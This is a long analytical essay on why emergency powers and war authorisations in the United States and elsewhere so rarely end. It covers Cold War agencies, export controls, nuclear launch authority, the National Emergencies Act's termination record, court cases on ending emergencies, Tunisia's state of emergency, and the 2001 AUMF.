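Most of what survived the Cold War had never depended on a declared emergency. The National Security Act of 1947 created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Council and the organisation that became the Department of Defense. Truman set up the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, by a secret directive in 1952. None of these bodies had an expiry date. In 1991 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan introduced the End of the Cold War Act, which would have given the CIA's functions to the State Department. It failed, and so did a second attempt in 1995.

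There is a reasonable argument for making the agencies permanent, since the United States has other enemies and would need intelligence in any century. But an institution is also much easier to keep than a declared emergency after the original enemy disappears, because nobody has to vote to keep it or claim that a crisis continues.

Congress passed the Export Control Act in 1949, partly to keep useful goods and technology from the Soviet bloc, and set it to expire in 1951. It renewed the act repeatedly and later replaced it with similar temporary laws. When Congress sometimes missed the deadline for renewal, presidents used emergency powers to continue the controls. A House subcommittee that Slater quotes found that they had used the Trading with the Enemy Act to continue routine export controls in 1972, 1974 and 1976. After IEEPA took over that act's peacetime powers, Ronald Reagan used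 IEEPA for the same purpose in 1983 and 1984.

The gaps in the export statute grew longer after the Soviet Union collapsed. Exporters wanted looser rules, some members of Congress wanted tighter ones, and they could not agree on a new statute. Presidents kept the controls in force by declaring emergencies under IEEPA, which was the legal basis for most of the system from 1994 to 2000 and again from 2001 to 2018. In August 2001, George W. Bush declared that because the export statute had expired, foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods was an unusual and extraordinary threat. Congress passed a permanent law in 2018.

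The law expired under its sunset clause, but the authority continued because the president treated the resulting gap as an emergency. Few people objected, because nearly everyone wanted some controls, and Congress could have stopped the practice. But a legislature that relies on an expiry date also has to check which other powers the executive could use after the law lapses.

Of the Cold War emergency powers, the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons is the least tied to any declaration and has the gravest consequences. No other official has to agree to a launch order, and Congress and the courts have no role. Presidential control began partly as a restraint on the military. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, Truman stopped the military from dropping another atomic bomb without his express authority, and in 1948 he approved a policy that reserved the decision to the president.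 Missiles later cut the warning of an attack to half an hour or less, so one person might have to decide within minutes whether to launch.

In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills argues that this authority changed the whole presidency. He starts with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, which officials ran in secret with money whose purpose most of Congress did not know. Wills thinks that the secrecy, the concentration of power in one person and the sense of constant crisis then spread from the bomb to the rest of government. If a president could end civilisation on his own authority, it was hard to insist that he needed permission for lesser things. The argument explains much about official secrecy, but it is harder to show that the bomb caused the other changes. Roosevelt had expanded emergency powers before the bomb existed, and Congress passed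 many of the 470 provisions for unrelated reasons.

Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons cannot be reconciled with democratic government because they remove two checks on war. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Scarry adds that older kinds of war also required the cooperation of large numbers of soldiers, who could refuse to fight. A nuclear war would need neither a vote in Congress nor the cooperation of a large army.

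The usual argument for letting the president launch nuclear weapons without Congress is that there would be no time for a vote while missiles were in the air. This argument is strong when the president is responding to an attack, but much weaker when the United States would strike first. In 2016, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war. It did not pass in that Congress or in several later ones.

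The end of the Cold War changed how the government used this authority, but not the authority itself. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert and withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and the stockpile fell sharply in the following years. No statute or proclamation had tied the authority to the Soviet threat, so no legal decision about it was required when that threat disappeared. The danger of nuclear war also continued after 1991, which is why the philosopher Michael Walzer's description of deterrence as a permanent emergency remains persuasive.

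### Why there was no garrison state

In January 1941 the American political scientist Harold Lasswell published *The Garrison State*, which forecast a much darker future than the one that followed. He thought the world might be moving towards states in which "specialists on violence", meaning soldiers and police, would be the most powerful group. His main reason was air power. Once bombers could reach any city, civilians would share the danger of war, and rulers could keep them in constant fear of it. Lasswell expected such rulers to direct production, compel everyone to work and let elections and legislatures wither. He thought this was probable but that people might still prevent it, so the fact that it didn't happen does not by itself refute him.

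The Cold War supplied the conditions he feared for more than forty years, with missiles as well as bombers. Yet American elections continued on schedule, civilians kept control of the armed forces and private firms still ran most of the economy. Aaron Friedberg argues in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) that three things stopped officials from building the state some of them wanted: Americans' long-standing suspicion of central power, political institutions that made proposals easy to block, and interest groups with reasons to block them.

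Friedberg traces this resistance across the resources a government needs for a long struggle. Truman repeatedly asked Congress for universal military training, which would have required a period of service from nearly every young man, but Congress never put it into effect. The draft ended in 1973. Plans to direct industry mostly failed, and the government bought more of its weapons from private companies than it made itself. Opposition to taxes limited the military budget, which fell from about 14% of national output in 1953 to under 5% by the late 1970s. Friedberg thinks these limits helped the United States win, because the Soviet Union came much closer to being a garrison state and exhausted itself.

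Friedberg's account is persuasive about money, manpower and industry, where one can count what the government took. It is less informative about secrecy and how much a president can do alone, which are what worry Wills and Scarry. The two accounts also fit together, because Friedberg connects resistance to taxes and conscription with Dwight Eisenhower's decision in the 1950s to rely heavily on nuclear weapons, which cost less than a huge standing army. Americans avoided some of the burdens of a garrison state partly by depending on weapons whose use only the president could order.

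Eisenhower defended the long-term approach in his farewell address on 17 January 1961. He said the danger from communism would be of "indefinite duration" and asked Americans less for the emotional, temporary sacrifices of a crisis than for a willingness to carry the burdens of a long struggle steadily. In effect, he proposed that the country stop treating a continuing threat as an emergency. A government that does this can set taxes and military budgets that people will accept for decades, but it has to justify them every year without promising that they will soon end.

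Eisenhower also saw the risk in this. In his farewell address, he said the country had been compelled to create a permanent arms industry because it could no longer improvise its defences when war came, and he warned against the unwarranted influence of what he called the military-industrial complex. He put his hope in alert and well-informed citizens. Yet in eight years as president he never ended the emergency that Truman had proclaimed over Korea, and it was still in force when he left office.

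## Who can end an emergency, and how often do they?

When Congress ended the old emergency powers in the 1970s, it also wrote rules for ending future emergencies. Under the National Emergencies Act, the president or Congress can end an emergency, and it lapses if the president does not renew it. Courts might also be able to declare one over, though the act does not provide for this. After fifty years, there are enough cases to see how often emergencies end in each way.

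### What the act requires

A president declares an emergency by sending Congress a proclamation and publishing it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), the declaration has legal effect only if the president specifies the laws under which he intends to act. As The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* points out, the National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency, so the president does not have to show that the situation meets a definition.

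The emergency then ends automatically after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. This resembles a sunset clause, except that the president can extend the emergency any number of times without a vote in Congress, which Rossiter's ninth condition was meant to prevent. The stated reason can be very brief. A September 2024 renewal notice, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, continues the emergency of September 2001 "Because the terrorist threat continues".

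Even a missed renewal may change little. Barack Obama renewed an emergency over Iranian oil early, in January 2017, and Donald Trump did not renew it until March 2018. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a table of every declaration up to June 2026, notes that the emergency technically lapsed for two months but still lists it as a single emergency that began in 1995.

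Congress also gave itself a duty to review emergencies: at least every six months, each house "shall meet to consider a vote" on whether to end each one. During the debate in 1975, Representative Romano Mazzoli said that Congress was deliberately forcing itself to confront emergencies periodically, and would take the blame as well as the glory. Congress has almost entirely ignored the duty. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) found that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held two such reviews in 1980, both of the Iran emergency. Its chairman was Frank Church, who had led the Senate's work on the act. The researchers found no public record of another meeting about ending an emergency until 2005.

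The National Emergencies Act gives legislators a fast procedure for ending an emergency. A committee has 15 days to report on the resolution, the full chamber must vote within three days after that, and a simple majority is enough to pass it. The act originally let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which passes both houses and does not go to the president. But in 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress amended the act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

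Before the change, the act let a majority in Congress end an emergency against the president's wishes. A president can now keep one in force with the support of 34 of the 100 senators, which is enough to sustain a veto.

### What happens when Congress votes

On 15 February 2019, Trump declared an emergency at the southern border after Congress had refused most of the money he wanted for a border wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Both houses voted again that September to end the emergency. Trump vetoed that resolution too, and the Senate voted 53 to 36 to override him, which was also short of two-thirds.

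The border emergency ended after an election. Trump renewed it on 15 January 2021, and Joe Biden terminated it five days later, on his first day in office. Trump restored it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Because these dates follow changes of president, they are little evidence of conditions at the border.

Congress has ended only one emergency under the act, the one Trump declared over COVID-19 in March 2020. The Senate twice passed resolutions to end it in 2022, but the House did not act on either. In early 2023 the House passed a new resolution by 229 to 197, and the Senate passed it by 68 to 23. Biden opposed the resolution, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies*, but he signed it on 10 April. He had already announced that he would end the emergency on 11 May, so the resolution ended it about a month early.

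Congress often doesn't much want to end emergencies, so the veto is only part of the reason they last. In July 2023 the House considered five resolutions to end emergencies concerning the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria. Each received at most 30 votes in favor and at least 381 against. Presidents had used these emergencies to impose sanctions under IEEPA, which requires a declared emergency. A representative who wanted to keep sanctions on a Congolese militia leader therefore had good reason to keep the emergency, even if they didn't believe the United States faced one.

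House leaders can also avoid a vote by switching off the fast procedure, since each chamber controls its own rules. They did this for further resolutions on the border emergency in 2019 and on COVID-19 in 2021. In 2025 the House blocked votes on Trump's tariffs, which he had imposed by declaring emergencies. The Senate voted 50 to 46 that October to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, but the vote had no effect without the House, according to *Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada* from Senator Kaine's office. The House voted to end it on 11 February 2026 by 219 to 211, a margin far too small to override a veto. PBS News' *House rebukes Trump's tariffs on Canada, passes SAVE Act* (2026) called the vote a largely symbolic rebuke. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* treats it as an example of why Congress struggles to constrain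 presidents.

The procedure may occasionally work without a vote. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, George W. Bush declared a limited emergency and suspended the law on construction wages that Nixon had suspended in 1971. Representative George Miller introduced a resolution to end the emergency on 20 October. Bush revoked the emergency 14 days later, just before Miller could have tried to force the resolution out of committee. The timing suggests that Bush wanted to avoid a vote, but members of his own party were also pressing him, so the act may have been only part of the reason.

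### How many emergencies have ended

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, lists 91 emergency declarations between November 1979 and June 2026. Its notes show that 47 were still in force and 37 had ended. The other seven, whose status is unclear, include the three that Trump made in February 2025 to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. Of the 37 that ended, presidents revoked 31, five lapsed because nobody renewed them, and Congress ended one.

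Half of the 47 emergencies in force had lasted more than eleven years, and twelve had lasted at least twenty. The oldest, which Jimmy Carter declared when Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in November 1979, was more than 46 years old. Emergencies that presidents revoked had typically lasted about five years. That comparison overstates how persistent the surviving emergencies are, because some of them will end too. Ten of the 34 emergencies that reached their tenth anniversary have ended. The emergency over Zimbabwe and the first one over Syria each ended after 21 years.

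Presidents have also been declaring new emergencies more often. The Spokesman-Review reported that they declared about seven per four-year term between January 1981 and January 2025. Trump declared eleven in the first 17 months of his second term.

The table below covers the 84 declarations whose status is clear, sorted by the subject given in each title. A few placements are debatable. For example, an order about investment in Chinese military companies is in the first row because its title names China.

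| Subject of the declaration | Declared | Revoked by a president | Lapsed or ended by Congress | In force, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular foreign country, government, armed group or conflict | 52 | 20 | 2 | 30 |
| A general danger, such as terrorism or weapons proliferation | 18 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| The expiry of export-control law | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Other (a hurricane, two pandemics, the border, energy, trade deficits, the International Criminal Court) | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

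Presidents have revoked four emergencies about general dangers, but each time another emergency still covered the same danger, so the difference between the first two rows is larger than it looks. Bill Clinton replaced three emergencies on weapons proliferation with broader ones, the last of which dates from November 1994 and is still in force. In 2019 Trump revoked a 1995 emergency on terrorists who threatened the Middle East peace process, but a wider one on terrorism remained. Trump had declared the two that lapsed, on the electricity grid and the supply of critical minerals, in the last year of his first term, and Biden did not renew them.

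By contrast, emergencies over a particular government or conflict often ended soon after a public event. George H. W. Bush revoked the one on Nicaragua in March 1990, a few weeks after the Sandinista government lost an election. He ended the one on South Africa in July 1991, after its parliament repealed the main apartheid laws. Clinton ended the one on Haiti on 14 October 1994, the day before the elected president returned from exile. The emergency over UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement, ended about a year after the movement stopped fighting.

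This supports the idea that emergencies are easier to end when people can recognise the end of the threat. People can see when an election or a ceasefire has happened, but no single event would show that drug trafficking was over. The emergency Clinton declared over narcotics traffickers in October 1995 has therefore outlasted several of the organisations it first targeted.

Whether an emergency ends depends less on the type of danger than on whether the declaration describes something that can end. In 2000 Clinton declared an emergency to protect a programme that turned uranium from Russian nuclear weapons into fuel for power stations. The emergency was about proliferation, but it concerned a fixed amount of uranium. Russia delivered the last of the fuel in 2013, and Obama, who had renewed the emergency in a new order, ended it in 2015. The 1994 emergency covers the spread of weapons of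 mass destruction anywhere, so it has no similar end point.

### The exceptions

Iran is the best-known exception. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the 1979 emergency. Another is Proclamation 6867, which Clinton issued in March 1996, after Cuban fighter jets shot down two small civilian aircraft, to control ships that might sail from Florida into Cuban waters. Trump renewed it in February 2026. In both cases, the event that led to the declaration ended quickly, but the hostile government remained. Presidents seem to have treated the government as the threat and the event as a sign of it. If so, Iran and Cuba fit the pattern after all, although a reader of either original declaration might reasonably have expected the emergency to end with the crisis it described.

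Libya is harder to explain because neither of its two emergencies ended when its regime fell. Ronald Reagan declared the first over its government in 1986, and George W. Bush ended it in 2004 because Muammar Gaddafi, who was still in power, had agreed to give up his weapons of mass destruction programmes. Obama declared the second in February 2011, when Gaddafi was attacking protesters. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October, but the emergency is still in force, now justified by the instability that followed.

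Bush's decision in 2004 suggests another reason why emergencies about particular governments end more often. A president needs a motive to revoke an emergency, as well as an end that people can observe. When the emergency is about a particular government, he can offer to end sanctions in exchange for something he wants, or end them to help a new government he likes. He gains nothing comparable by ending an emergency on proliferation or cyberattacks, because no single government or organisation can promise to stop them.

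Some emergencies continue after their original reason has gone. In 2014 Obama ended the main protections for Iraq's oil revenue under a 2003 emergency but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. Bush's export-control emergency of August 2001 was still in force in June 2026, nearly eight years after Congress passed a permanent export-control law, and a few older sanctions still depended on the emergency. To end such an emergency, a president must check which orders rely on it and find another legal basis for any he wants to keep, whereas renewing it takes only a short notice.

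A president who ends an emergency can declare another if the danger returns. Presidents have declared second emergencies over Nicaragua, Libya and Burma, each within hours or days of deciding they needed one. This weakens the argument that a government should keep emergency powers in case it needs them again, at least where it can act as quickly as it can with sanctions.

Emergencies inside the United States also tend to end when they concern an event and continue when they concern a lasting condition. Those over Katrina, the 2009 influenza pandemic and COVID-19 have all ended. Trump's declarations on the border, energy supply and trade deficits remain in force. The title of the trade declaration refers to "large and persistent" deficits, and if the president himself calls a danger persistent, there is unlikely to be an obvious time to revoke the emergency.

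### Can a court declare an emergency over?

If the president will not end an emergency and Congress cannot, someone affected by it might ask a court to end it. The US Supreme Court came close to doing so in *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924). Congress had imposed rent control in Washington, D.C. in 1919 because the war had filled the city with government workers. It extended the law twice, and in 1922 it declared that the housing emergency still existed. The owners of an apartment building argued that the emergency was over.

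Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a law which depends on an emergency may cease to operate when the emergency ends, even if it was valid when Congress passed it. Courts owed respect to Congress's statement that the emergency continued, but they were not bound by it if it was obviously mistaken. Holmes noted that the government now employed fewer people in Washington and that builders might have added many homes. He said the Court would have had to hold that the law had stopped operating if the only question had been its validity in 1924. But the dispute concerned rents in 1922, so he sent the case back to a lower court to establish the facts for that year.

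The decision shows that a court can recognise the end of an emergency when it can examine the relevant facts, such as rents, vacant flats and new buildings. Judges have been far more cautious when the emergency is a war.

The US government interned Kurt Ludecke, a German, during the Second World War. In January 1946 the attorney general ordered his deportation under a law of 1798 that applies during a declared war. Germany had surrendered eight months earlier, and Ludecke argued that the power had ended. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a war continues in law until the political branches end it, for example by a treaty or a statute. He left open whether a court could ever find that a war had in fact ended while the government formally kept it going. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought it was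 a fiction that the country was still at war with Germany in the sense the law required. Congress did not formally end the state of war until October 1951. The majority thought that deciding when a war was over was not the Court's job. Uncertainty about the facts cannot have been its only reason for caution, because a threat is unlikely ever to end more clearly than Germany's did when it surrendered.

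After the attacks of September 2001, the United Kingdom declared a public emergency and detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The detainees argued before the European Court of Human Rights that an emergency had to be temporary. In *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the court replied that its case law had never explicitly required this, and that the conflict in Northern Ireland showed an emergency could last for many years. The UN Human Rights Committee, by contrast, has said that measures suspending rights must be exceptional and temporary.

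The detainees still won on the main point. The European court accepted that there was an emergency but found the detention disproportionate, because the power applied only to foreigners although some of the danger came from British citizens. Britain's highest court had reached a similar conclusion in 2004, and Parliament replaced the power the following year. The judges therefore helped to end one power without deciding whether the emergency was over. The European court also said that an emergency's length might affect whether a measure was proportionate, which gives later judges some basis for demanding more justification as the years pass.

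In 1999, the Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the High Court of Justice to strike down the state of emergency that had been in force since 1948. By then the Knesset, Israel's parliament, had to renew it at least once a year. The government argued mainly that many ordinary laws depended on the declaration, rather than that it needed every emergency power. It said it was gradually rewriting those laws so that the emergency could end. The case stayed open for thirteen years while this work continued.

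In May 2012 the court dismissed the petition. Justice Elyakim Rubinstein accepted that Israel still faced serious threats, called it a normal country that was also not normal, and urged the government to finish separating its laws from the emergency. The long case probably pushed officials to do work they would otherwise have neglected. But the ruling set no date or condition for ending the emergency, and the Knesset has continued to renew it.

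The US Supreme Court had a chance to consider the question again in 2026, when businesses and states challenged the tariffs Trump had imposed under IEEPA. The government argued that judges could examine how the president had responded to an emergency but not whether one existed. The Preamble reports that an appeals court judge doubted that the requirement of an urgent threat could limit the president if courts could not review it.

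In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise any tariffs, because its power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The Court ruled only on the scope of the power and did not decide whether drug trafficking or trade deficits were real emergencies.

But the difficulty of ending emergencies did influence part of the opinion. In a passage that only two other justices joined, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, including the one from 1979. On the government's view, he wrote, the president could gain the power to impose tariffs by declaring an emergency, no court could review that declaration, and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop him. Roberts thought Congress was unlikely to have given away its power over tariffs on such terms without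 saying so clearly. On this reasoning, judges have more reason to read emergency powers narrowly when the emergency is hard to end.

Trump ended the tariffs on the day of the ruling. About a month later, on 24 March 2026, he renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year. The decision greatly benefited people who had been paying the tariffs, but the president could still use the declaration to exercise any power that IEEPA does grant.

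### What long emergencies do to democracies

Most of the American emergencies support sanctions on foreigners, and many citizens never notice them. Emergencies that let the police search homes or ban meetings are more dangerous to democracy. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency than when none was in force.

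This 75% increase is relative, so its practical importance depends on how common decline is otherwise. If, hypothetically, four democracies in a hundred would decline in a year without an emergency, seven in a hundred would decline in a year with one. Most democracies under an emergency would still not decline that year, but the difference would matter over a decade.

It is also hard to know how much of the increase the emergencies caused. An insurgency, a coup attempt or an economic collapse can both lead a government to declare an emergency and damage democracy in other ways. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts is also more likely to declare an emergency. Researchers can adjust for dangers they can measure, but nobody can reliably measure a leader's intentions. This finding is therefore good evidence that emergencies are a warning sign, but weaker evidence that ending one would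 protect a democracy. It also does not show whether a ten-year emergency is worse than a short one.

On 24 November 2015 a suicide bomber attacked a bus in Tunis and killed twelve members of Tunisia's presidential guard. The president declared a state of emergency, and his successors have kept renewing it. According to The New Arab's *More than a decade of Tunisia's state of emergency* (2026), the state of emergency lets the Interior Ministry ban gatherings, impose curfews, search homes and monitor the press without a judge's permission. The 1978 decree behind it allows renewable periods of up to 30 days. President Kais Saied renewed it for one month in January 2026 and then for eleven more, to 31 December.

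Mahdi Elleuch, a Tunisian political analyst, says governments first justified the emergency as a way to fight terrorism, and later sometimes as a way to fight corruption. Changing the justification makes it even harder to tell when an emergency should end, because success against the first threat no longer settles the question.

Tunisia was a democracy under a state of emergency for almost six years. People under house arrest or travel bans went to court, and some won. Judges questioned whether the 1978 decree was constitutional. A 2018 draft law would have limited the president's powers and given parliament oversight of emergencies, but parliament never adopted it.

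In July 2021 Saied suspended parliament, which he later dissolved, and began to rule by decree. He relied on a separate constitutional clause about imminent danger, so he did not need the emergency of 2015. Tunisia's decline therefore fits the correlation that Lührmann and Rooney found, but the emergency was probably not its main cause. Ziad Dabbar, the head of the journalists' union, says that the authorities mostly use other laws against reporters, including one of Saied's own decrees.

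Tunisia's emergency became more dangerous after 2021 because the institutions that had restrained it were weaker. Legislators who left it in place in 2018 could still rely on courts to correct its worst uses. Saied later dissolved the council that protected judges' independence, and Elleuch says the capacity to resist emergency measures has largely disappeared. By the time Tunisians had most reason to want the emergency ended, the president was both using it and deciding whether to renew it.

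## Why has the war on terror had no agreed end?

Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the U.S. Congress passed the law that presidents have used ever since to fight al-Qaeda and the groups that came after it. The operative part of the *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001), known as the 2001 AUMF, is a single sentence. It lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organisations or persons that he determines planned, authorised, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those responsible. Its stated purpose is to prevent them from committing any future acts of international terrorism against the United States.

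The law has no expiry date and does not name a group, country or region. It defines the enemy as anyone the president decides was connected to the attacks. It also aims to prevent future attacks, not only to punish the people behind the first ones, and a president could not finish preventing attacks while any of those people remained free.

A law that authorises a war can also describe how the war ends. In January 1991 Congress authorised force to carry out United Nations resolutions demanding that Iraq withdraw from Kuwait, and anyone could see when the Iraqi troops had left.

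The 2001 AUMF also removed a time limit on military operations. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. The AUMF counts as approval for every operation under it. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had served in the Justice Department under George W. Bush, testified to the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) that presidents had read such authorisations so broadly that the resolution was irrelevant wherever they applied.

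### How the enemy changed

Many members of Congress believed they were approving force only against those with a link to the September 11 attacks, according to *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF* (Goldsmith, 2026). Government lawyers soon applied the 2001 law to "associated forces" too, a phrase that does not appear in it. They relied on the law of war, which lets a country fight those who join its enemy. Congress accepted the phrase in a detention law at the end of 2011. Two months later Jeh Johnson, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, defined an associated force as an organised armed group that had entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and was fighting the United States or its coalition partners.

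This definition is reasonable for a single new ally, but it lets the list of enemies grow while the original enemy shrinks. *Obama's AUMF Legacy* (Bradley and Goldsmith, 2017) describes how, by 2016, the United States had removed the Taliban from power and killed Osama bin Laden, and al-Qaeda's other leaders from 2001 were dead, captured or in hiding. In the same years, al-Qaeda affiliates appeared in Iraq, Yemen, Syria and Somalia.

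In September 2014, Barack Obama's administration decided that the 2001 AUMF also covered the Islamic State. The group grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, which did not exist in 2001. Al-Qaeda had publicly disowned the Islamic State in February 2014, and by then the group was fighting al-Qaeda's own branch in Syria, so it was hardly an ally. The administration argued, as El Espectador's *El legado del 11-S* recounts, that the Islamic State was the successor of al-Qaeda in Iraq. On that reasoning, a group that had come within the law by joining al-Qaeda remained covered even after breaking with it.

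A Brown University study found that by 2021 presidents had relied on the AUMF for operations in at least 22 countries (cited in Bomboy, 2026, *Authorizing Military Force after the 9/11 Attacks*). In 2025 Donald Trump used it to strike Islamic State targets in Nigeria. If Congress had named only al-Qaeda, presidents would have had to ask for a new vote on each later enemy, and each request would have given legislators a chance to consider whether the original war was over.

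Some lawyers have proposed a middle course. Lawfare's *Reactions to Foreign Relations Committee Hearing on the AUMF* supports a revised law with a formal procedure for adding groups, so that Congress and the public could see each addition. This would be better than secret lists, but it would not end the war unless someone also had to remove groups that were no longer dangerous.

### The war authorisations in 2026

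Congress did eventually end two other authorisations, both concerning Iraq: the 1991 law on Kuwait and the October 2002 law that preceded the invasion. Iraqi troops left Kuwait in February 1991 and Saddam Hussein's government fell in April 2003, so both laws stayed in force for more than twenty years after their main purpose had ended.

Even so, repeal took six years of attempts. According to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025), the House first voted in 2019 to add repeal of the 2002 law to the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it. The House voted to repeal both laws in 2021, and the Senate did so in 2023. As JURIST's *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq military authorizations* (2025) explains, neither vote took effect because the two chambers had not acted in the same Congress. In October 2025 the Senate approved the repeal again, this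 time by voice vote. TRT World's *US Senate unanimously endorses repeal of 2002 Iraq invasion authorisation* reports that this took a few seconds, with no debate or objections, although some Republicans had privately said they still opposed it.

In December 2025, Trump signed the defence bill that repealed both Iraq war authorisations. *Empowered and audacious win* (2026), by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, calls it the first repeal of a war authorisation since that of the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which Congress had passed for the Vietnam War. The repeal shows that Congress can formally end a war authorisation, but this was an easy case because the enemy government no longer existed, Iraq had become a partner of the United States, and presidents rarely used either law. The main recent exception was in 2020, when Trump's administration cited the 2002 law in partly justifying its killing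 of the Iranian general Qassim Soleimani.

The 2001 AUMF is still in force, and Congress has never amended it. Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Thomas Massie introduced a bill to repeal it in December 2025, but the bill had made no progress in the House by September 2026. That month, *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (Dixon 2026) argued that successive administrations had stretched the law beyond any reasonable interpretation. Goldsmith thinks the law matters much less than it once did, because the government holds few detainees, some terrorist threats have withered, and Congress has approved and managed the fighting through other measures. Presidents have also developed theories under which the Constitution lets them use force without congressional approval.

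These theories may make repealing the AUMF less useful. The Trump administration relied mainly on the president's constitutional powers when it began bombing boats in 2025 that it said were carrying drugs, and Trump did not cite the AUMF for the war with Iran in 2026. Repeal would still remove one legal basis for detention and for strikes on groups such as the Islamic State, but it would not necessarily end the fighting, just as the expiry of export-control law did not end export controls.

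### Attempts to say when the war would be over

Judges and officials have tried several times to describe an end to the war. The Supreme Court tried in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the case of Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan in 2001 and held by the military as an enemy combatant. The law of war allows a country to hold captured fighters until active hostilities end. In an ordinary war this limits detention, but Hamdi feared that in this one it could mean detention for life.

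Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four of the nine justices, accepted that the AUMF allowed the government to hold Taliban fighters while American troops were still fighting the Taliban. She also held that Hamdi must have a chance to challenge the basis for his detention before a neutral decision-maker. But she warned that the usual understanding of how long detention could last "may unravel" if the conflict turned out to be entirely unlike the wars that had shaped the law of war. She did not think this had happened by 2004, and did not explain how a later judge would recognise it. The government released Hamdi after he agreed to give up his citizenship.

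Jeh Johnson described the war's end more concretely in a speech at the Oxford Union on 30 November 2012. He said the United States would reach a "tipping point" when it had killed or captured so many leaders and operatives of al-Qaeda and its affiliates that the group could no longer attempt or launch a strategic attack on the country. Al-Qaeda, as the organisation Congress had authorised the military to pursue, would then be effectively destroyed. At that point, he said, the government should stop treating the campaign as an armed conflict and leave the remaining individuals mainly to the police and intelligence agencies. He declined to predict when this would happen.

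Six months later, on 23 May 2013, Obama said in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington that "this war, like all wars, must end". He promised to work with Congress to refine the AUMF and ultimately repeal it, and said he would not sign laws that expanded it. He also said that no president could promise the total defeat of terror, and that people would see victory in ordinary life, such as parents taking their children to school, rather than in a surrender ceremony. This was a sensible thing to tell the public, but nobody could use it to choose a date for repeal, because parents were already taking their children to school in 2013.

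Sixteen months after the speech, Obama's administration applied the AUMF to the Islamic State. In February 2015 he sent Congress a draft authorisation for that war which would have expired after three years. The draft would have left the 2001 AUMF in force, so its expiry date would have limited the president much less than it seemed to. Congress did not pass the draft, and the operations continued under the 2001 AUMF.

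The last of these attempts concerned Moath al-Alwi, a Yemeni whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, since 2002. He argued that the conflict had lasted so long, and changed so much, that the government no longer had the authority to detain him. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2018 because the hostilities, though long, had not ended. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case, *Al-Alwi v. Trump*, in June 2019. Justice Stephen Breyer, who had joined O'Connor's opinion in 2004, wrote separately that it was "past time to confront the difficult question" she had left open. He noted that al-Alwi might spend the rest of his life in detention because of his status as an enemy combatant a generation earlier.

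No other justice joined the statement, and it had no legal force. *Justice Breyer and the AUMF* (Vladeck, 2024) calls Breyer's vote in *Hamdi* decisive and describes two later cases in which he tried to persuade his colleagues to revisit the ruling, which they never did. Al-Alwi left Guantánamo in January 2025, when the government sent him and ten other Yemenis to Oman. Officials did not have to say that the war was over to transfer them. El Espectador reported in September 2026 that fifteen men were still at Guantánamo, three of them without charge.

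A workable end condition needs an observable fact, someone required to check for it, and a legal consequence if it occurs. O'Connor's warning had a legal consequence, because a detainee could ask a court to release him, but she gave judges no fact to look for. They mostly deferred to the government on whether hostilities continued, as the Supreme Court had done after Germany's surrender. Obama proposed repeal as the consequence but did not say what would trigger it. Jeh Johnson described a fact, but no law required anyone to check for it or do anything once it occurred.

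Jeh Johnson's description of a tipping point was still the most useful, and by 2026 there was a fair case that al-Qaeda had passed it. Hindustan Times' *How counterterrorism has empowered Donald Trump's imperial presidency* reports one fatal al-Qaeda attack inside the United States since 2001, in which a Saudi air force officer killed three people at a naval base in 2019. An American drone strike killed bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in 2022. Fewer than 1% of Americans now call terrorism the country's most important issue. The claim that al-Qaeda is only waiting is hard to disprove, because it is difficult to learn from quiet years, but the same claim could be made just as easily in another twenty-five years.

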